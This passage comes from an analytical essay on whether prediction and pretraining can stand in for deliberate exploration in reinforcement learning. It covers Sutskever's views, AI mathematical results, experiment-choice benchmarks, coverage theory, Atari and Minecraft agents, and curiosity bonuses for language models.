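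An appendix to Branwen's essay lists exploration, along with meta-learning, memory and reasoning, among "DRL-elicited capabilities", meaning capabilities that deep reinforcement learning brings out. The appendix was written after the 2020 essay, since it discusses SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model directs a robot. The original essay makes a strong case that prediction leads to understanding, but its evidence that training leads to exploration comes mainly from systems that learned by acting.

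Even for those systems, Dactyl does not solve the problem of sparse reward. A network learns to probe because probing sometimes leads to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge a beginner gets almost no reward, so training has nothing to strengthen until some other process finds the first key. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, treated exploration as a condition of learning when he said of the company's system for the video game Dota 2 that, as long as it "can explore, it will learn, given enough time" (quoted by Branwen). An advocate could answer that a system might learn to explore on easier tasks and then do the same on harder ones. That is possible, but it depends on how well the habit generalizes.

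### Sutskever in 2023 and 2025

Sutskever's emphasis on generalization has also changed. In 2023, when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever answered, "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance." He argued that to predict a token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the thoughts and feelings of the person who wrote it. A user could then ask the model what someone with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model might be able to extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data.

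Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His argument is weakest where it extrapolates beyond ordinary people's text. A model could learn to predict how a brilliant physicist would sound without being able to predict what she would discover, and ordinary people's text has few examples of such discoveries. In the same 2023 interview, he said that the current approach would go very far but would probably not be the final form of artificial general intelligence, and that he expected whatever came next to combine several older ideas.

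By November 2025 he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the age of scaling ran from roughly 2020 to 2025 and the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He did not believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Companies were also scaling reinforcement learning, and he expected their current approach to keep improving but to "go some distance and then peter out."

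Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student does well after 100 hours, and both he and Patel expected the second to have the better career. Evolution might explain part of people's advantage, since they inherit excellent vision and movement. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He inferred that people might have "just better machine learning, period." He said he had opinions about the principle behind it but could not discuss them freely. His company is pursuing such ideas, so he has a stake in the diagnosis.

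Part of Sutskever's explanation is that people can judge their own progress. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone giving her rewards, because she can tell how well she is doing. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the usual training of reasoning models, he said, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it produces a solution to be graded. A value function could show much earlier that an approach was failing.

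Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggested that the human value function is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution."

This comes close to supporting a built-in drive, but a value function estimates progress toward a goal, while a curiosity bonus rewards new information whether or not it helps with the goal. Sutskever also did not rule out the by-product view. When Patel asked whether pretraining might implicitly supply something like emotions, Sutskever said it could, though this was not obvious. He added that a system without a value function could do anything that a system with one could, only more slowly. His point about mathematics also favors a better general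 learning method over a complicated inheritance from evolution.

Sutskever also described a way to get varied exploration without a novelty bonus. If several agents work on the same problem and can see what the others are trying, each has a reason to try something different. He thought this might help with current models being so similar, which he blamed on their training on much the same text.

### Mathematical invention in 2026

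On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Roughly, the conjecture states that a problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

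*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable, but wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test." A code here is a way of writing information so that a few spot checks can expose errors. The new code differs from the "long code" and "short code" that specialists already knew. A system that learns from human text can therefore do more than rearrange what people have written, and Sutskever's 2023 answer looks right on that point.

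The proof does not show that next-token prediction was enough, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while answering for the performance of the company's 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours gave surprising gains.

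Another result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given scaffolding to search through proof strategies. This supports the strong scaling hypothesis over the module-by-module approach, but it doesn't show how much of the model's inventiveness came from text and how much from reward. In both cases, people also chose the problem.

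### Choosing experiments

Answering research questions by experiment is closer to what a curious learner does. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model described each experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carried it out, and the model read the report and decided what to try next. Each run had up to 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

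Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), where an efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the experimental compute. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first workable solution, while newer ones more often kept finding improvements late in a run. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this skill may be a by-product of general gains in ability, because developers may not yet be training for it directly. If so, it is good evidence for the scaling advocates, but Jaffe and Sherburn are guessing about training that the developers have not described.

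Better prediction may make exploration more efficient, since a model that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in each run. The best model closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise. Prediction could plausibly lead to good exploration in this way, without any reward for surprise.

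The models were still weaker than the experts at judging which results mattered. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When the team withheld the scoring function from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of which problem to study, which is a large part of what people mean by curiosity.

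None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing by that standard either, which makes the result less damning. *InnovationEval*, a test by the research group Epoch AI, puts more weight on invention. Agents must find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars.

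Epoch has also given models its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For the November round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, they tended to stop at a first attempt and reuse known ideas. A more curious system might do better, but so might one with better judgment or more training on long projects, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

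The models in these tests had all been trained further after pretraining, so their results can't establish whether predicting text is enough. A more direct test would compare what a single base model can do before and after reinforcement learning.

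## Human data in place of exploration

Developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model, which is a language model as it stands after pretraining. This eases the problem of sparse reward, because the base model has learned from people who explored and wrote down what worked. Given an equation, it will probably try to isolate the unknown, because people do that in its training text. Some of its attempts earn reward, and training can make those more likely. Scaling advocates conclude that human data can replace exploration.

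### What a good starting point is worth

Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and only the complete answer earns reward. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens chooses each token at random, so its chance of finding the answer on each attempt is (1/50,000)^20, or about 10^−94. A curiosity bonus would hardly help, because almost every unfamiliar string is gibberish.

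A base model does far better, but how much better depends on the probability it gives each right token once the earlier ones are in place:

| Probability of each right token | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | About 10^94 |
| 0.3 | About 29 billion |
| 0.7 | About 1,250 |
| 0.9 | About 8 |

Khatri's team gave its model 16 attempts at each problem. A model at 0.7 would find this answer in about one of every 80 such rounds, which is enough to start learning. If training then raised the probability to 0.9, the model would succeed about once in 8 attempts. A model at 0.3 would almost certainly never start learning. Real problems often have many acceptable answers, which improves the odds, but solutions can run to thousands of tokens.

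### Coverage

Researchers call the quantity that matters here coverage, meaning how much probability a base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

Here π_base is the base model's probability for a response, and π\* is the probability under the best model that training could produce under a penalty for moving away from the base model. A high C means poor coverage. In the example, if the best model nearly always gives the right answer, C is about 1,250 for the base model at 0.7 and 29 billion for the one at 0.3.

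Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage makes any algorithm in their framework slow, whatever exploration rule it uses. The algorithm can use the model only by drawing samples from it, and in the worst case the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to C, up to a limit set by the penalty.

However, exploration can still reduce the amount of reward data needed. A response may need a person or a slow proof checker to score it, so scores can be much harder to get than samples. If a standard method samples from the current model and learns from the scores, the number of scores it needs may also grow with C. A method called XPO adds a bonus for exploring, and the number of scores it needs doesn't depend on C. But nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently, and Foster and colleagues prove that changing the training objective alone can't reduce both the scores and the computation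 needed. Their own algorithm uses extra computation to sample from the base model and narrow the search, then picks informative responses to score.

These proofs cover a simplified case, roughly a network in which only the last layer learns. In that case, pretraining makes good answers common enough to find, and deliberate exploration reduces the number of answers that someone has to check.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

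Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tried to replace exploration with one recording of a person playing for about 15 minutes. Their system starts each attempt near the end of the recording and plays from there, without copying the player's moves. Once at least 20 per cent of its attempts match the player's score from that point, the starting point moves earlier, until the system is playing the whole game.

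The search is always short because the system has already learned what comes next. In a toy task where any wrong step sends the player back to the start, getting through N positions takes on the order of 2^N steps with random search and N² with this method. For 20 positions, that is about a million steps compared with about 400.

The system scored 74,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, slightly more than the recording's 71,500. Burda and colleagues' system, which used a curiosity bonus, had averaged 8,152, but it played with "sticky actions". These make the game harder by randomly repeating the previous action, so that a system can't succeed by memorizing a route. When Salimans and Chen tested their trained system with sticky actions, its average fell to 10,000, almost the same as the 10,070 of Burda's largest run. Their system had also trained on about 50 billion frames, against 16 billion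 for that run. But it hadn't trained with sticky actions, and doing so might have helped it cope with them, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

The method also had help beyond the recording. The players used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and training had to restart the game from saved moments, which a robot can't do in the physical world. The method worked much less well on Pitfall! and Gravitar.

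Agent57, Branwen's example of module-by-module engineering, was a high point for built-in exploration on Atari. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained 32 playing styles, ranging from one based only on points to one that gave strong weight to novelty. A controller chose among them based on their scores. The novelty reward combined Burda's random-network error with a memory of what the system had already seen in the current game. Agent57 was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall!, where Burda's system had found no positive reward and an average human scores 6,464.

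The novelty reward was decisive in only a few games. A related system with a similar controller and no novelty reward beat the benchmark on 54 of the 57. The last game on which Agent57 beat the benchmark was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. The main difficulty in Skiing was connecting early mistakes with a penalty that comes at the end. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the total to 390 million frames but kept Agent57's novelty reward.

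### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first gather wood, make tools, find iron and smelt it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used videos of people playing. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid contractors to play while software logged their actions. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of this play learned to infer the actions from the pictures. The team used this network to label the actions in some 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a model to predict a player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token.

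The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning. A model without pretraining earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. Even when facing a tree, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. The pretrained model learned to make furnaces but couldn't smelt iron, probably because its initial chance of doing so was too low. To fix this, the team first trained the model further on a subset of the same videos, chosen to show the early game. After reinforcement learning, this version found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for human players under the same ten-minute limit.

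DreamerV3, the system Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. It learns to predict the results of its actions and practices inside those predictions. It has no novelty reward and explores through an entropy term, which favors varied actions. All ten runs found at least one diamond.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
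|---|---|---|
| Human play used | About 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Main rewards | Points for 15 kinds of item, with later items generally worth more | 1 point for each of 12 milestones |
| Controls | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with ready-made crafting commands |
| Time limit per game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Steps of reinforcement learning | About 14 billion | 100 million |
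| Games with a diamond by the end | Almost 20 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

DreamerV3 shows that the task can be learned without human play, at least with easier controls. But people still supplied knowledge to both systems through the rewards. Baker and colleagues rewarded collecting what a player would need to make a diamond pickaxe. DreamerV3 was rewarded for milestones from the first log to the diamond, so neither system had to find a single distant reward. In Hafner and colleagues' Atari tests, which had no added milestones, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall!.

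*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later system in the same series that was trained only on recorded human play. Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft, then improved on the recorded behavior by reinforcement learning inside its simulation. It obtained diamonds without practicing in the real game, using a hundredth of the data used by the version of Video PreTraining that also learned only from recordings. Human data replaced exploration of the real game, though the system still tried out actions in its simulation.

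### Can a model without a goal supply a prior?

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the general case in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divided reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, which are what a system knows before it starts. Researchers had worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then hoped that turning games and websites into training environments would be enough, but a system that mastered Dota 2 still couldn't use a computer. In Yao's view, the missing part was the priors, which came from pretraining on language, not from reinforcement learning.

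Yao also used this to explain why reasoning helps. Letting a system write out thoughts before acting gives it endlessly more things to try, which should make random search hopeless. But with a language prior, many of the thoughts are useful, and the system can carry them over to new tasks.

Patel made a similar case to Sutton, suggesting that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton replied that imitation doesn't give the model a prior, because a prior is an initial belief about what is true or right, and a model trained without a goal has nothing for such a belief to be about.

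Video PreTraining is good evidence against this objection. Its base model was trained only to predict what players would do, not to get diamonds. Reinforcement learning added that goal afterward, and the pretrained model learned the task, while a model without pretraining failed. The pretraining played the role that Yao and Patel describe, whether or not "prior" is the right word for it.

Sutton's stronger argument is about the long run. He accepted that researchers can always start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, and that in principle this needn't do any harm. In practice, he said, people get locked in and the pattern of "The Bitter Lesson" repeats, though he admitted he was speculating about the psychology. In an essay after the interview, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program,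 which learned from human games before it played itself. AlphaGo became superhuman, which is evidence against the claim that human data prevents later learning. But AlphaZero did better without human games, which fits Sutton's prediction about which approach wins in the end.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of the right movements to copy. He regards trial and error and prediction as the basic ways that animals learn. Patel granted that imitation doesn't explain everything infants do, but he pointed to skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic, which involve too many steps for one person to work out, so each generation has to copy its elders and then make adjustments. Sutton agreed but still called imitation a small addition to trial and error. If both are right, a learner can use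 human data to avoid repeating searches that earlier people had to make.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If the base model can already produce good answers, reinforcement learning may only be making them more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, supports this view. The team compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when both had many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and as training went on, the trained models could often solve a narrower range of problems.

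By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning. This fits the substitution argument fairly well, because it shows that a model can gain from another system's exploration even when its own training adds little.

In 2025 Wen and colleagues disputed this result, arguing that a base model with many attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. When Wen's team also required the reasoning to be correct, reinforcement learning did extend what the models could do. But guessing can't explain everything, because Yue's team found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

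Another possibility is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. The ProRL project at Nvidia, also in 2025, trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue's conclusion, in this case for training that follows a curriculum.

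Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible string some probability, so strictly speaking, the base model can already produce any answer. But in the 20-token example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.3 would need about 29 billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems raised that probability to 0.7, the model would need only about 1,250, and in practice it would have gained an ability. Yue's results suggest that the usual methods in 2025 rarely achieved this, and ProRL's suggest that they can.

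### Adding curiosity to a pretrained model

A middle position is to use a pretrained model to guide curiosity. In a 2023 method called ELLM, Du and colleagues described an agent's situation to a language model, asked it to suggest goals, and rewarded the agent for achieving them. An ordinary novelty bonus rewards anything unfamiliar, whereas a language model told that the agent is next to a tree may suggest chopping it down. In Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, and in a simulation of household tidying, the agents tried more of the sensible behaviors during training. On later tasks, they usually matched or outperformed agents trained with other methods.

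By 2025 several teams were adding intrinsic rewards to language model training. Dai and colleagues gave one bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability, and another when several estimates of the likely reward disagreed. Scores on AIME problems were about 3 points higher than with the same training without the bonuses. He, Fried and Welleck found that a standard training method for formal theorem proving reinforced common solutions and neglected rare ones. They gave extra reward for correct proofs that the model had been unlikely to write, and the model then solved more problems when it had many attempts.

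Tuyls, Foster and colleagues measured novelty using the pretrained model's internal representations, so that a response counted as new if it differed in content and not just in wording. On the 2024 AIME problems, their 7-billion-parameter model did as well with 80 attempts as a conventionally trained version did with 256. This threefold reduction is much smaller than the gap between a blank model and a pretrained one in the worked example. But the conventionally trained version was also pretrained, so the bonus still helped after pretraining.
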